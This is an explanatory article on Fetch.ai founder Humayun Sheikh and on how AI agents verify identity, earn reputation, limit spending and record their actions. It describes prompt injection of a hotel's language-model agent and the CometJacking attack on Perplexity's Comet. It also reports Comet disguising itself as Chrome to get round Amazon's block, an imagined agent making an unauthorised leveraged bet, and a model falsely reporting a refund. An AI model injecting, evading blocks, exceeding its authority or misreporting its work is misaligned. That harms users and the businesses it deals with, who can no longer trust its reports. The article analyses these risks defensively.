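# Humayun Sheikh on trust, identity and safety among AI agents that trade with each other

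## Who Humayun Sheikh is and the trust problem he describes

Humayun Sheikh is the founder and chief executive of Fetch.ai, a company in Cambridge, England, that builds AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for a person or organisation, including by calling other software. He is particularly interested in agents that deal with one another. He envisions a traveller's assistant finding a hotel's agent, agreeing a booking with it and paying, without the traveller or anyone at the hotel reading the exchange. This works only if each side has some reason to trust the other's agent. Much of what Sheikh says in public, and of what his company builds, concerns what could provide that reason.

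Before working on AI agents, Sheikh worked in commodities trading and invested early in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in January 2014. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of the crypto industry, lists him as chairman of the commodities trader Mettalis from 2013 to 2017. He told VentureBeat that he was one of DeepMind's first five people and its first investor: "My check was the first one in." Other accounts of DeepMind's early funding don't mention him. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which retells Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind, describes the angel investor David Gammon backing the founders in 2010 and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund paying $2.3 million for nearly half the company that December. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called Thiel its first "major" investor, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than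 DeepMind's cofounders*. Sheikh may well be right, since he could have made a smaller investment before Thiel's, but the claim rests on his own word.

Proceeds from the sale to Google paid for the first years of Fetch.ai. Work began in 2015, according to VentureBeat. Sheikh founded the company in 2017 with Bilal Hammoud and Toby Simpson, a former head of software design at DeepMind. Fetch.ai launched a digital token, FET, on the exchange Binance in March 2019. By November 2025 the company had about 70 staff and had raised about $60 million. Sheikh also chairs the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a group of blockchain-based AI projects, according to CoinDesk's 2025 speaker biography, *Humayun Sheikh*.

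He therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. Fetch.ai sells what he recommends. It invites companies to claim a "verified brand agent" on its page *Turn your business into an AI-ready storefront*, and its token is used to pay for services on its network. Fetch.ai is likely to have more customers if businesses worry more about whether agents can trust each other.

### An agent that trades for its owner

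Fetch.ai's early name for its product was the "autonomous economic agent". Such an agent does economic work and trades with other agents on behalf of its principal, the person or business that owns it. It is "autonomous" because it works without constant instructions, and "economic" because its narrow purpose is to produce value for its owner.

The idea of intelligent agents is much older than Fetch.ai. In *Fetch.ai*, a joint paper from the University of Oxford and the company, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) trace such agents back at least three decades and complain that the developers of the present wave have mostly ignored that experience. People disagree about how much independence an agent should have. According to *AESP* (2026), a proposal for a rival payment protocol, Fetch.ai's original design assumes full autonomy, and the proposal instead puts agents under human control.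 Sheikh's own requirement sounds milder than full autonomy. "There has to be a hint of autonomy within an agent," he told the podcaster Dietmar Fischer, who quotes him in *Why Every Business Will Need An AI Agent*.

A parking trial in Munich shows the idea at a small scale. Fetch.ai and Datarella, a Munich blockchain company, launched it in November 2020 at a city-centre office garage belonging to Connex Buildings. As Fast Company described it, the garage's agent would set its price by the number of free spaces, which it got from a camera system. The driver's agent sat in a phone app, where the driver had already set what they would pay and where they were willing to park. On a morning when the driver had to come in to the office, the two agents would agree on a price and the app would book the space. Closer spaces would cost more.

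Carey (2020) reported in *Munich mobility trial rewards users for not parking* that registered users would also earn FET for every minute their car was not in the garage, at a rate that varied with the space available. One FET was then worth less than five US cents. Sheikh told SiliconANGLE (2020) that a 10% fall in car use across Munich, a figure he assumed, would save 34,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. These reports date from the trial's launch and contain no measured effect on traffic. They describe the design and what its backers hoped for, including a city-wide run that Sheikh's team was planning for a trade show in September 2021 (Electronics360, 2020). Fast Company noted that San Francisco had already reduced driving with demand-based parking prices, which supports the pricing but does not show what bargaining between agents would add.

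In Munich, the driver's agent had little need to check that the garage's agent was genuine, because there was one landlord and the same two companies backed the whole scheme. Sheikh wanted to extend the system to garages across the city. Agents would then have more need to check each other, because there would be many garage owners and the agents would come from many developers.

### Trust signals made for human readers

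Fetch.ai described the problem in *The Trust Gap* (2026), an unsigned essay published on 13 March on its website for business customers. A person deciding whether to trust an online shop recognises the logo, looks at the domain name, reads the reviews and perhaps notices the padlock beside the address. The company argues that each of these signals relies on human judgement, so they don't work when no person is involved. An agent that deals with another agent needs credentials it can check by computation, which would establish whom the other agent represents, what it has permission to do and how it has behaved before.

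The company names three things that can go wrong without them. An impostor's agent poses as a well-known brand and deals with its customers. A customer's agent cannot verify an honest business and picks a competitor. A regulator asks for a record of who authorised what, and the business has none. Fetch.ai calls these scenarios "not theoretical" but gives no actual case. *The New Digital Battleground* (2025), a company post from the previous December, described counterfeit agents as already emerging but also gave none.

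The padlock is a poor example of a signal closed to software. A browser shows it only after checking a certificate that ties the site to its domain name, and an agent can run the same check. An agent built on a language model can also read reviews, and its training text will have included famous brand names. False reviews and copied logos can mislead it, but they can mislead people too. The company therefore exaggerates when it writes that the world is "starting essentially from zero", but the web does lack a common way for an agent to show whom it acts for and what that principal has allowed.

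Sheikh's own closest statements instead emphasize names and being found. "Think of this as ICANN for agents," he said, referring to the body that coordinates internet domain names, in the company's November 2025 press release, *Fetch Combines Personalized AI with Multi-Agent Collaboration to Handle Complex Consumer Tasks*. In the same release he credited Google with creating "discoverability and trust for websites" and said his company was laying the same foundation for agents. He told VentureBeat that Fetch.ai's way of verifying brands was "reusing the trust layer the web already spent decades building". That description is hard to reconcile with starting from zero, and it is the more accurate of the two.

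People with no stake in Fetch.ai have noticed the same gap. Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, wrote in 2026 that the internet's trust systems assume a human at the keyboard. He looks at the problem from the business's side. A login page can establish who a customer is, but no agreed standard lets a shop tell whether an agent acts for that customer and within what limits. His organisation has formed a working group on the question, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a programme aimed at "scalable trust infrastructure" for many agents, each with its own objectives.

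"Trust" covers four separate questions here, which the parking garage illustrates. The first is who an agent is, since it may belong to the garage or to a fraudster collecting payments. The second is what an agent may do. The driver might allow their agent four euros a day, or let it book a month ahead without asking. The third is what an agent did. If a charge for three spaces appears on the driver's account, someone has to establish which agent agreed to what. The fourth is what happens when many agents interact. The agents of ten garages could each cut prices sensibly and together send every driver in the district to the same street.

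Settling one of these does not settle the others. An agent with a verified identity can still overspend, and a complete record of the overspending does not recover the money. Businesses already have this problem with their own agents. According to an article in Fortune (2026), they have tools to register agents, enforce policies and log activity, but lack independent evidence that an agent kept to its limits.

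### Signatures, hash chains and blockchains

Fetch.ai's answers lean on some standard cryptography, which it did not invent and which works the same way wherever it turns up.

A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that lets others check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The agent's software generates two mathematically related keys, both very large numbers. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public key. Suppose the garage's agent wants to offer space 14 at four euros until noon. It puts the offer and its secret key through a formula to produce the signature, then sends the signature with the offer. The driver's agent puts the offer, the signature and the garage's public key through a companion formula, which returns either "valid" or "invalid". The result is "invalid" if someone changed four euros to forty on the way, or if the signer used a secret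 key other than the garage's. If the keys are long enough, no computer now in use can work out the secret key from the public one, so the garage can safely publish the public key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the signer is the garage or that space 14 is free. To tie a key to a name, people need a registry they trust, and Fetch.ai runs one called the Almanac. But a thief who copies the secret key can sign as well as its owner, so the company overstates the protection when it writes in *The Trust Gap* that "No one can impersonate a verified agent".

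Signatures protect single messages. To protect a whole history, engineers use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a record: the same record always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice any change to the record gives a different one. In a hash chain, each record carries the fingerprint of the one before. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th record and H is the fingerprint function, then the *n*th fingerprint is

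*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Say a garage keeps such a log of 100 bookings and somebody later changes the price in booking 40. Booking 40's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in booking 41. Correcting it there changes booking 41's own fingerprint, so booking 42 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A forger who controls the entire log can still recompute every later fingerprint in well under a second. The forgery can then be detected only if somebody else has kept a copy of the last genuine fingerprint.

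A blockchain is a ledger in the form of a hash chain, which many computers keep jointly under a common rule for agreeing on the next entries. To rewrite an old entry, a forger would have to control or win over a large part of the network. Miller (2026), in *How Fetch.ai's New System Enhances Trust in AI Agents*, reported that Fetch.ai launched a tool in May 2026, the Agent Execution Verification System (AEVS), that puts receipts for agents' actions on a blockchain, or "on-chain". However, a false entry lasts as long as a true one. *AESP* cites an analysis of language-model agents on blockchains which found that such systems gain resistance to tampering but lose means of oversight.

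### The twelve-month prediction

How much this trust problem matters depends on how many businesses use agents. In June 2025 Sheikh predicted that within 12 months every website, business and service would have an AI agent representing it, according to Benzinga's *AI Agent Collectives, DAOs Are Overhyped Crypto Narrative, CEO Says*. The article quotes him as saying "Everything will be represented by agents. Everything," but the 12-month limit comes from its paraphrase.

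By June 2026 this had not happened. Some of the plainest evidence comes from Sheikh and his company. Two months after the prediction, he said on a podcast that "all we are seeing is a lot of gimmicky stuff", according to FXStreet's *Fetch.ai CEO Humayun Sheikh challenges crypto hype, calls for "substance over memecoins"* (2025). Six months after it, in *The New Digital Battleground*, Fetch.ai was still trying to persuade businesses that they needed an agent at all. In January 2026 Sheikh said on Fischer's podcast that anybody with a website "should have an agent, or will have an agent", but gave no date. In March the company conceded in *The Trust Gap* that most businesses had never had to think about whether a machine would trust them. The same month, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) that urged brands to court agents acknowledged that many might still be trying to block automated visitors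 from their sites.

VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that Agentverse, Fetch.ai's directory and hosting platform, had more than two million agents. Two days after that launch, the company wrote of "nearly 3 million active agents" in *The Dawn of the Age of Agents* (2025), and a year later it advertised "millions" on its home page, *Search and Discover*. These figures count agents, and one developer can register many. Fetch.ai had itself reserved thousands of the brand names on the platform, which their owners had yet to claim. Sheikh estimated at the time that 90% of AI agents never get used, which he attributed to the lack of a directory.

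Growth has been much faster on the customer's side. Solis, who writes on technology and business, cites a 2026 report by the security company HUMAN Security, which put the rise in traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers at 7,851% in a year, presumably from a small base. So Sheikh was right that software would increasingly do people's browsing for them. But an agentic browser uses existing web pages made for human visitors, and it doesn't need the business to have an agent. As these browsers improve, restaurants and airlines have less reason to set up agents of their own.

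## How an agent proves who it represents and earns a reputation

Registration in the Almanac, Fetch.ai's registry of agents, gives an agent an address that nobody can use without its secret key. Registration doesn't show who owns the agent, but if the agent acts for a business, a separate check can then tie it to that business's web domain.

### Registration in the Almanac

A developer begins with a secret phrase, which Fetch.ai calls a seed. The company's software library uses the seed to generate the agent's pair of keys and an address that starts with "agent1". The same seed always gives the same address, while an agent without a seed gets a new random address each time it runs, according to *Agents address*, a page of Fetch.ai's technical documentation. Other agents use the address much as people use a username. The agent also has a wallet, with a separate address, from which it can pay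 fees.

The software then registers the agent with the Almanac contract, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that the network's computers run jointly). According to Fetch.ai's *Registering in Almanac Contract*, the agent's software signs a sequence number with the secret key and submits the signature, and the contract checks that it matches the agent's address. The number goes up with each successful registration, so an eavesdropper cannot register by resending an old signature.

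The registration also lists the agent's endpoint (the web address where it receives messages) and its protocols (the kinds of message it understands). In an example from *The Almanac*, a developer building a taxi service can search for agents that declare a taxi protocol. But the procedure relies on the word of the agent's developer and doesn't test whether the agent can actually send a taxi.

Each entry expires after a set number of blocks, the batches in which a blockchain adds new records. After that, a search for the agent returns nothing. The software renews the entry when it is about to expire or when its details change, according to *src.uagents.registration*. An agent that stops running therefore drops out of the directory. Expiry does not ensure that "permissions always reflect current authority", as Fetch.ai claims it does in *The Trust Gap*, because renewal takes only another signature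 from the same key. If a hotel dismisses the contractor who runs its agent, and the contractor keeps the key, the contractor can keep renewing the entry.

Once two agents have registered, one can look up the other's endpoint and send it a signed message. The receiving agent checks the signature before it acts, according to *The Trust Gap*.

Only part of this system is on-chain. The contract and its entries are on Fetch.ai's blockchain. The same software also registers each agent with the Almanac API, a web service, and logs the two registrations separately. Search, rankings, handles and badges belong to Agentverse, the company's own platform. So when Fetch.ai calls the Almanac "tamper-proof", this can apply to the contract's entries but not to search results, which the company can change as any website owner can.

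Fetch.ai also writes that agents register with "verified metadata" about whom they represent. But metadata is optional in the software, and the only check the registration guide describes is the signature. A fraudster can therefore register an agent, name it after a hotel chain and sign its messages with a valid signature.

### Borrowing trust from domain names

Fetch.ai launched Fetch Business in November 2025 to deal with that fraudster. Sheikh described the process to VentureBeat. The owner of a domain adds a short code snippet to its website's back end, which lets Fetch.ai's system run a cryptographic challenge. If the site passes, the company's agent gets a handle, such as @Hilton, and a badge, which VentureBeat compared to a social network's blue check. The badge stays with the agent on any other platform that integrates with Agentverse.

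In challenges of this kind, the applicant generally gets a new code and must put it somewhere only the domain's owner can write to. A fraudster who cannot change anything at hilton.com cannot pass. Under the current procedure in Agentverse's *Verifications*, the owner adds a line of text, called a TXT record, to the domain's public settings instead of putting a snippet on the site. This is usually done through the company that sold them the domain. The principle is the same, and firms that issue website certificates use similar checks.

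This is what Sheikh meant by reusing the trust the web has already built, and it is a good reason for the design. Hilton's customers already know its domain, the domain system ensures that only one party holds it, and Fetch.ai doesn't have to decide which of several applicants is the real Hilton. But the method can only prove control of a domain. In *Fetch Combines Personalized AI with Multi-Agent Collaboration to Handle Complex Consumer Tasks*, Sheikh said that anyone who sees @AlaskaAirlines can "know it's the real Alaska Airlines, with access to their actual systems". The domain check supports the claim about identity, but it doesn't show that the agent has access to the airline's live seats and prices.

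Handles are weaker evidence than badges. Developers choose their own, according to Agentverse's *Setup Guide*. Fetch.ai has reserved brand names, which should keep strangers from taking @Hilton, but a variant such as @HiltonBookings may still be available. The company's marketing also blurs the difference between registering and verifying an agent. *Your Brand Has an Agent. Does It Have a Verified One?* (2026) lists three steps to a verified agent, none of which is a domain check.

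### A false hotel agent

Suppose a traveller has booked a room at the Hotel Aurora, whose website is aurora.example. The hotel's agent has registered and carries a badge for that domain. A week before the trip, a fraudster's agent messages the traveller's agent, claiming that the deposit has failed and asking for €200.

The fraudster could put the hotel's own agent address on the message. The traveller's agent would then check the signature against the hotel's key, find that it doesn't match, and reject the message. Or the fraudster could use their own address and simply call the agent "Hotel Aurora". The signature would then be valid, because the fraudster did sign the message, and an agent that checks only signatures would send the money. The missing badge stops this fraud only if the traveller's agent requires a badge for aurora.example before it pays.

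The fraudster can still pass both checks by buying aurora-bookings.example, adding the TXT record and receiving a genuine badge for that domain. If the traveller's agent looks for a badge without comparing the domain with the one on the original booking, it will be fooled, as people are by lookalike websites.

The fraudster could also steal the hotel's secret key and use it to renew the registration, so expiry would not help. With the key, the fraudster could also change the endpoint so that guests' messages reach the fraudster's server. This would go on until the hotel noticed and moved its badge to an agent with a new key.

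Or the fraudster could manipulate the hotel's real agent without needing the keys. If a language model runs the agent, an attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a guest's special request. The agent might then ask every guest to pay into a new account, and it would sign each request with the hotel's genuine key. Security researchers have shown that such attacks work on commercial agents. In one attack, which they named CometJacking, a single click could make the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser steal its user's data.

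### Agents that act for a known user

Sheikh's design assumes that each agent acts for a particular person. ASI:One, Fetch.ai's personal assistant, passes a user's requests to other agents and stores each user's preferences separately. Sheikh told VentureBeat that people could let an agent post on social media "on your behalf". In *The Trust Gap*, Fetch.ai says that an agent's permissions should link to "a human chain of authorisation" that others can inspect.

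The current system does not fully enforce the rule. In *Introducing AgentRank* (2025), a post about its search engine, Fetch.ai acknowledged that it does not know who owns agents outside Agentverse, such as those that run on a developer's own computer. Website verification also suits businesses much better than their customers, because few travellers have a domain. The Hotel Aurora can prove its identity to the traveller's agent, but the traveller's agent has no equivalent way to show whom it acts for.

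Amazon has been fighting in court over a shopping agent that did not identify itself. The agent, part of the Comet browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, logs in to a customer's Amazon account and shops there at the customer's request. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. He wrote that Amazon had blocked the agent in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, it alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human shopper. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats "bullying".

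In one sense Perplexity kept to Fetch.ai's rule. The user was known, because Comet shopped from the customer's own account. But Amazon couldn't see that software was doing the shopping. Browsers normally identify themselves to each website with a short line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify the agent and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). A signed identity would be harder to fake than a user-agent string, which any program can copy. But better cryptography wouldn't have solved Perplexity's problem, because identifying its agent honestly would have shut it out, so Sheikh's scheme works best when the business wants agents as customers.

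The courts have so far mostly sided with Perplexity. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. It found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the injunction on 4 August because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Retail Insight Network noted that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them. The court let that ruling stand on 10 September.

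Amazon has since turned to contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it filed an amended complaint on 21 September that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing either, and Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. It was still undecided whether a shop may turn away an agent that its own customer has sent.

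### How Agentverse ranks agents

A verified agent may still be bad at its job. A traveller's agent choosing between ten genuine hotels would look at how each has treated earlier guests. Fetch.ai writes in *The Trust Gap* that interaction history affects which agents people find, and that the agents with the strongest "trust credentials" appear first.

Fetch.ai publishes the factors in its agent ranking but not their weights. Agentverse's *Ranking* lists recent and total interactions, successful tasks, a verified domain and whether the agent is active. It also lists a well-written description, a custom handle and a recognisable avatar, which have little to do with trust. Agentverse's *Agent Testing* mentions "more nuances" in how the factors combine but doesn't explain them. Secrecy makes the ranking harder to game, which is also why search engines keep their formulas private, but it means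 a hotel cannot find out why a rival appears above it. The same guide tells developers to write a "search-optimized" description, although Fetch.ai had promised in *The New Digital Battleground* that discovery would not depend on search engine optimisation.

Some of the ingredients of an agent's reputation are easy to inflate. According to Agentverse, an "interaction" includes every run of a task that an agent performs on a timer. The example program in Fetch.ai's registration guide writes "Hello" to its own log every three seconds. If Agentverse counted each run, that agent would collect 28,800 interactions a day without dealing with anybody. The setup guide also advises developers to reach ten interactions with "real or test prompts".

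Success is harder to fake, but it is a narrow measure. A language model marks the agent's reply as successful or unsuccessful by comparing it with the agent's own description, without checking whether the room existed when the guest arrived. Guests could report that, but Agentverse stores human feedback without yet using it in these evaluations, even though its ranking page lists "positive feedback" as a factor.

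AgentRank, which Fetch.ai added in April 2025, is a more serious attempt. It adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. Each message from one agent to another counts as a link, and an agent scores highly if other high-scoring agents message it often. Fetch.ai recalculates the scores daily from the last 30 days of messages. It first removes messages between agents with the same owner, because a developer could otherwise raise an agent's score by having their other agents message it repeatedly.

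### Sybil attacks

That developer would be carrying out a Sybil attack, which means creating many false identities to gain influence or a good reputation. The simplest target is an average rating. Say a bad hotel's agent has 10 honest ratings that average 2 out of 5. Its owner creates 40 more agents, and each gives it a 5. The new average is

(10 × 2 + 40 × 5) / 50 = 4.4.

The agent now ranks above an honest competitor with 4.2. In general, raising the average of *n* honest ratings from *a* to a target *t* takes *n*(*t* − *a*)/(5 − *t*) false ratings of 5, so the attack takes fewer false ratings when the agent has few honest ones. With 1,000 honest ratings, the bad hotel would need 4,000 false ones.

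AgentRank resists the simplest version of this fraud, but its filter works only when Fetch.ai knows who owns the agents. A fraudster can open several accounts, or run agents outside Agentverse, where the company doesn't know the owners. Fetch.ai doesn't explain how it treats messages from those agents. If it counts them, ordinary PageRank can give a rough idea of the effect. In PageRank, an agent that receives no messages still has a small minimum score, *b*, and with the usual settings it passes on 85% of that to the agents it messages. Fifty fake agents that message only the bad hotel would raise its score from *b* to *b* + 50 × 0.85*b*, or 43.5 times the minimum.

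How much this costs depends on the price of an identity. Fetch.ai's guides differ on whether registration currently costs anything. According to Agentverse's *Agents Ranking*, agents that Fetch.ai hosts can register on the main network at no extra cost within a subscription plan, while agents on a developer's own computer need some FET in their wallets. A higher fee would deter attackers, but also the small businesses that Fetch.ai hopes to attract. Requiring a verified domain from each agent that gives a rating would add several euros per identity and exclude most ordinary customers.

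The problem extends beyond Fetch.ai. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) argue in *Internet 3.0* that agents are harder to rank than web pages because there is no public record of their dealings. Anyone can count the links between pages, but each platform keeps its data on agents private.

### Public feedback and outside credentials

*ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, would make some of that record public. It has an identity registry, in which each agent is a unique digital token, and a reputation registry for feedback. Both are already running on Base, a blockchain that works with Ethereum, according to Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*. Because the feedback is on-chain, anyone can read it and calculate their own score, for instance by ignoring reviewers they don't know. On Agentverse, Fetch.ai calculates the score and users see the result.

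Public feedback can still be false. The proposal lets reviewers attach proof of payment, which helps because the bad hotel's 40 false guests would each have to pay for something. But they would be paying their creator, who would lose only the transaction fees. The identity tokens can also be transferred, which is useful when somebody buys a hotel and wants its agent too, but this could let a fraudster buy an agent for its good record.

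Another approach is to rely on people who already know the business. cheqd, a company that sells digital identity systems, has announced a partnership with the alliance that Sheikh chairs. It plans to bring "verifiable credentials", which are signed statements by one party about another, to ASI:One's language model and to Agentverse. A tourist board could sign one stating that the Hotel Aurora has a licence, and a traveller's agent could check the signature without contacting the board. A trust registry would list whose signatures count, so the fraudster couldn't invent a tourist board. Running forty false agents wouldn't help him get a credential either. But somebody has to decide which issuers belong on the list, and a new hotel may have no issuer to vouch for it. Agentverse's current page on verification doesn't mention cheqd. Agentverse offers only website checks so far, with plans to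 add email checks and a badge for agents that Fetch.ai's staff have reviewed.

### Identity and good conduct

A known agent can still behave as badly as an unknown one. A domain check doesn't make a hotel honest, and identified agents can pick up bad habits from one another. Concordium, a blockchain company with a competing registry, acknowledges this about its own product: "The badge means accountable. It does not mean endorsed."

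Nobody can do much about an agent's bad conduct without knowing who it represents. If the Hotel Aurora's agent takes deposits for rooms that don't exist, a guest who knows which business it represents can complain, demand the money back or sue. Agentverse can remove the agent, and other agents can refuse to deal with it. None of these remedies works if nobody can tie the agent to an owner.

It is a good reply as long as the owner cannot easily start again. An established hotel would lose a lot by abandoning a domain its guests have known for years. But a fraudster can create a new seed in seconds and buy a new domain for a few euros, probably without giving a name that a court could use. Agents therefore have reason to be wary of a new identity even when it passes every check, and to risk only small sums on it until it has a record.

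## Spending limits, human approval and records of what an agent did

The simplest way to risk only a small sum on an agent is to give it access to no more than that. The payment system for ASI:One, Fetch.ai's personal assistant, works this way. The user can also ask to approve each payment. The company offers developers a separate tool that records an agent's actions.

### The dinner payment of December 2025

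On 18 December 2025 Fetch.ai announced what it called the world's first payment between AI agents, in *World's First AI-to-AI Payment for Real-World Transactions* (2025). While two friends were offline, their personal agents on ASI:One agreed on a dinner plan, booked a table through the reservation service OpenTable and paid.

Fetch.ai didn't name the restaurant, give the amount or explain what the money bought. The payment was presumably a deposit or the price of a set menu, and it probably went to the restaurant rather than from one agent to the other, so "AI-to-AI" describes the planning better than the payment. The company also claimed that autonomous AIs had never before carried out real-world transactions for people. That is doubtful, because Visa reported in 2025 that its work with other partners had already produced hundreds of controlled purchases by agents.

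The payment system gives each agent its own wallet, with a spending limit set by the user. The agent has no access to the user's personal wallet. To pay by card, it uses a temporary Visa credential in place of the real card number, so a thief who later breaks into the restaurant's records won't find the user's card details. The agent can also pay in FET or in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one US dollar. The user can require their own approval before any payment goes through.

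A temporary credential can restrict what an agent buys as well as hide a card number. Lobo (2025), in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce*, describes Visa's own system, in which a user might tell an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes for no more than $100. Visa's network checks each of the agent's purchases against such rules, and only that agent can use the token that replaces the card number. A credential for the dinner could have been limited in the same way to a restaurant booking and a set amount. Fetch.ai mentions only the protection of card details, so it isn't clear whether its credentials have these restrictions.

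In the announcement, Sheikh praised the system for letting agents act "without waiting for us to intervene", "all while keeping users in control". Both can be true only if control means setting the rules beforehand. Approving each payment is a different kind of control, but the friends must have left that option off for that dinner, because they were offline and couldn't approve anything. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar wallet, which gives the agent a one-time card and lets the user approve each request in a phone app. This is safer, but a user who is asleep or on a plane may lose the table.

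Fetch.ai "tentatively" planned the full rollout for January 2026. The company doesn't seem to have announced a launch or published usage figures, so it is unclear whether this happened. It does offer developers code that lets one agent charge another. The seller's agent sends a request with a price and a deadline, and the buyer's agent accepts or rejects it. If the payment is in FET, the seller's agent can check on the blockchain that the money has arrived before it delivers. But this code doesn't show that ordinary users of ASI:One can have their agents pay for dinner by Visa.

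### What a $200 limit covers

If a user gives an agent $200 for restaurants and the limit works, the agent can spend at most $200, even if it has a bug, is defrauded or uses bad judgement. An attacker who takes over the agent by prompt injection can't reach the user's savings. This is a strong protection because it doesn't depend on the agent being clever, or on anyone foreseeing what might go wrong.

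The user has much less protection against mistakes within the limit. The agent could book a vegetarian a non-refundable $180 dinner at a steakhouse, or pay 40 mistaken booking fees of $4.95 each, which are easy to overlook but come to $198. If the system let the user approve only payments above $50, the user would not be asked about any of these fees. Someone who chose to approve every payment would get 40 requests, and might soon start approving them without reading.

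The period a limit covers also matters. A limit of $200 a month allows losses of up to $2,400 a year, and a limit of $200 per payment doesn't cap the total. Fetch.ai calls the wallet a "controlled budget", which suggests a cap on the total, but doesn't say whether or how often the budget refills.

Some tasks also need a large limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses the money on an unauthorised leveraged bet. The agent needs access to all $10,000 to do the job, so a spending limit would not have saved any of it. A rule about what the agent may buy would have helped more.

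A wallet limit also doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to pay more than the wallet holds. Sheikh said that agents would turn opportunities into "experiences, purchases, and commitments". An agent might book a table for eight and accept a no-show fee of $50 a head. If nobody turns up, the fee comes to $400, and the restaurant may pursue the user for the $200 that the wallet can't cover.

An agent's $200 payment is safer by card than in USDC or FET, because a cardholder can dispute a card payment, while a transfer of either token is generally final unless the recipient agrees to send it back. Users mainly control how much the agent can spend, although Fetch.ai promises them "full control".

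### One receipt, step by step

Fetch.ai's tool for finding out what an agent did when a payment goes wrong is the Agent Execution Verification System (AEVS), which the company still labels a beta version. AEVS records tool calls, which are an agent's requests to other programs, for example to issue a refund. The claims about AEVS come from the company, and Sheikh himself doesn't seem to have discussed it in public.

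In *Every tool call, signed*, Fetch.ai gives the example of an agent that refunds $142 to customer user_91 for invoice 8842. The agent's language model writes, "Refund of $142 sent," but it could write that even if nobody had sent a refund. AEVS therefore ignores what the model writes and makes its record when the agent's software calls the refund tool.

A developer sets this up by adding a few lines to the agent's program. When the agent calls the refund tool, AEVS intercepts the call and records the tool's name, the time and the inputs (the customer, amount and invoice) in a receipt. It then lets the call go ahead and adds the tool's output to the receipt, or the error message if the call failed.

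Next, the software signs the receipt. According to the product's documentation, *AEVS*, it can do this with an HMAC, a code that it computes with a secret key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Fetch.ai, which shares the key with its customer, can therefore rely on the HMAC, but an outsider can't. For outsiders, the receipt also carries a digital signature, which they can check with a public key. A key management service holds the signing key and uses it without letting other programs copy it.

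The software also links each receipt to the one before, in a hash chain like the garage's log of bookings. Suppose the agent made three calls: it looked up the invoice (*r*₁), issued the refund (*r*₂) and emailed the customer (*r*₃). The fingerprints are

*h*₁ = H(*r*₁, *a*), *h*₂ = H(*r*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(*r*₃, *h*₂),

where *a* is a starting value, called the anchor. The anchor depends on the session, so that receipts from two separate runs of the agent can't end up in one chain, according to *Agent Execution Verification System*, the notes for the first release.

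Say an employee later changes $142 to $42 in *r*₂ to hide an overpayment. As in the garage's log, the altered receipt no longer matches the *h*₂ that went into *h*₃, and its signature also fails. Anyone who checks the chain would see a status such as "mismatch" or "broken" instead of "linked".

A hash chain is less effective at revealing that the last records are missing. If the employee deletes *r*₃ before anyone else has a copy, *r*₁ and *r*₂ still fit together. Sending receipts off the agent's computer quickly therefore helps. AEVS first saves them on that computer in an encrypted file and, by default, sends them to Fetch.ai's servers every five seconds. If the connection fails, the file holds up to 10,000 receipts. After that, the software drops the oldest and marks the gap.

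Anyone with the receipt's reference number can then look it up on Fetch.ai's website without an account. For the refund, they would learn that the signature is valid, which tool ran and that it reported success. By default, only the owner can view inputs and outputs, so they wouldn't see the $142. The owner can instead publish this data or keep it off Fetch.ai's servers. If it is kept off the servers, the receipt contains only fingerprints of the data, which an auditor has to compare with the business's own copy.

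Businesses should choose the setting before they start recording receipts. In a discussion on the *AEVS* page of Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, the AEVS team said that redacting an old receipt would break its cryptographic integrity. A business that has already recorded its customers' card numbers in full can change the setting only for future receipts.

### What a receipt does not prove

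Fetch.ai acknowledges the main limit in its documentation. A receipt proves that the software recorded the call and the result that the tool reported, "not that an external system actually performed the action". If the payment provider reports "success" and the bank rejects the transfer overnight, the receipt still shows a successful refund. The receipt is better evidence than the model's own message, but somebody has to check the bank records to find out whether user_91 received $142. The team's claim on Product Hunt that AEVS proves "what your agent said happened has happened" therefore goes too far.

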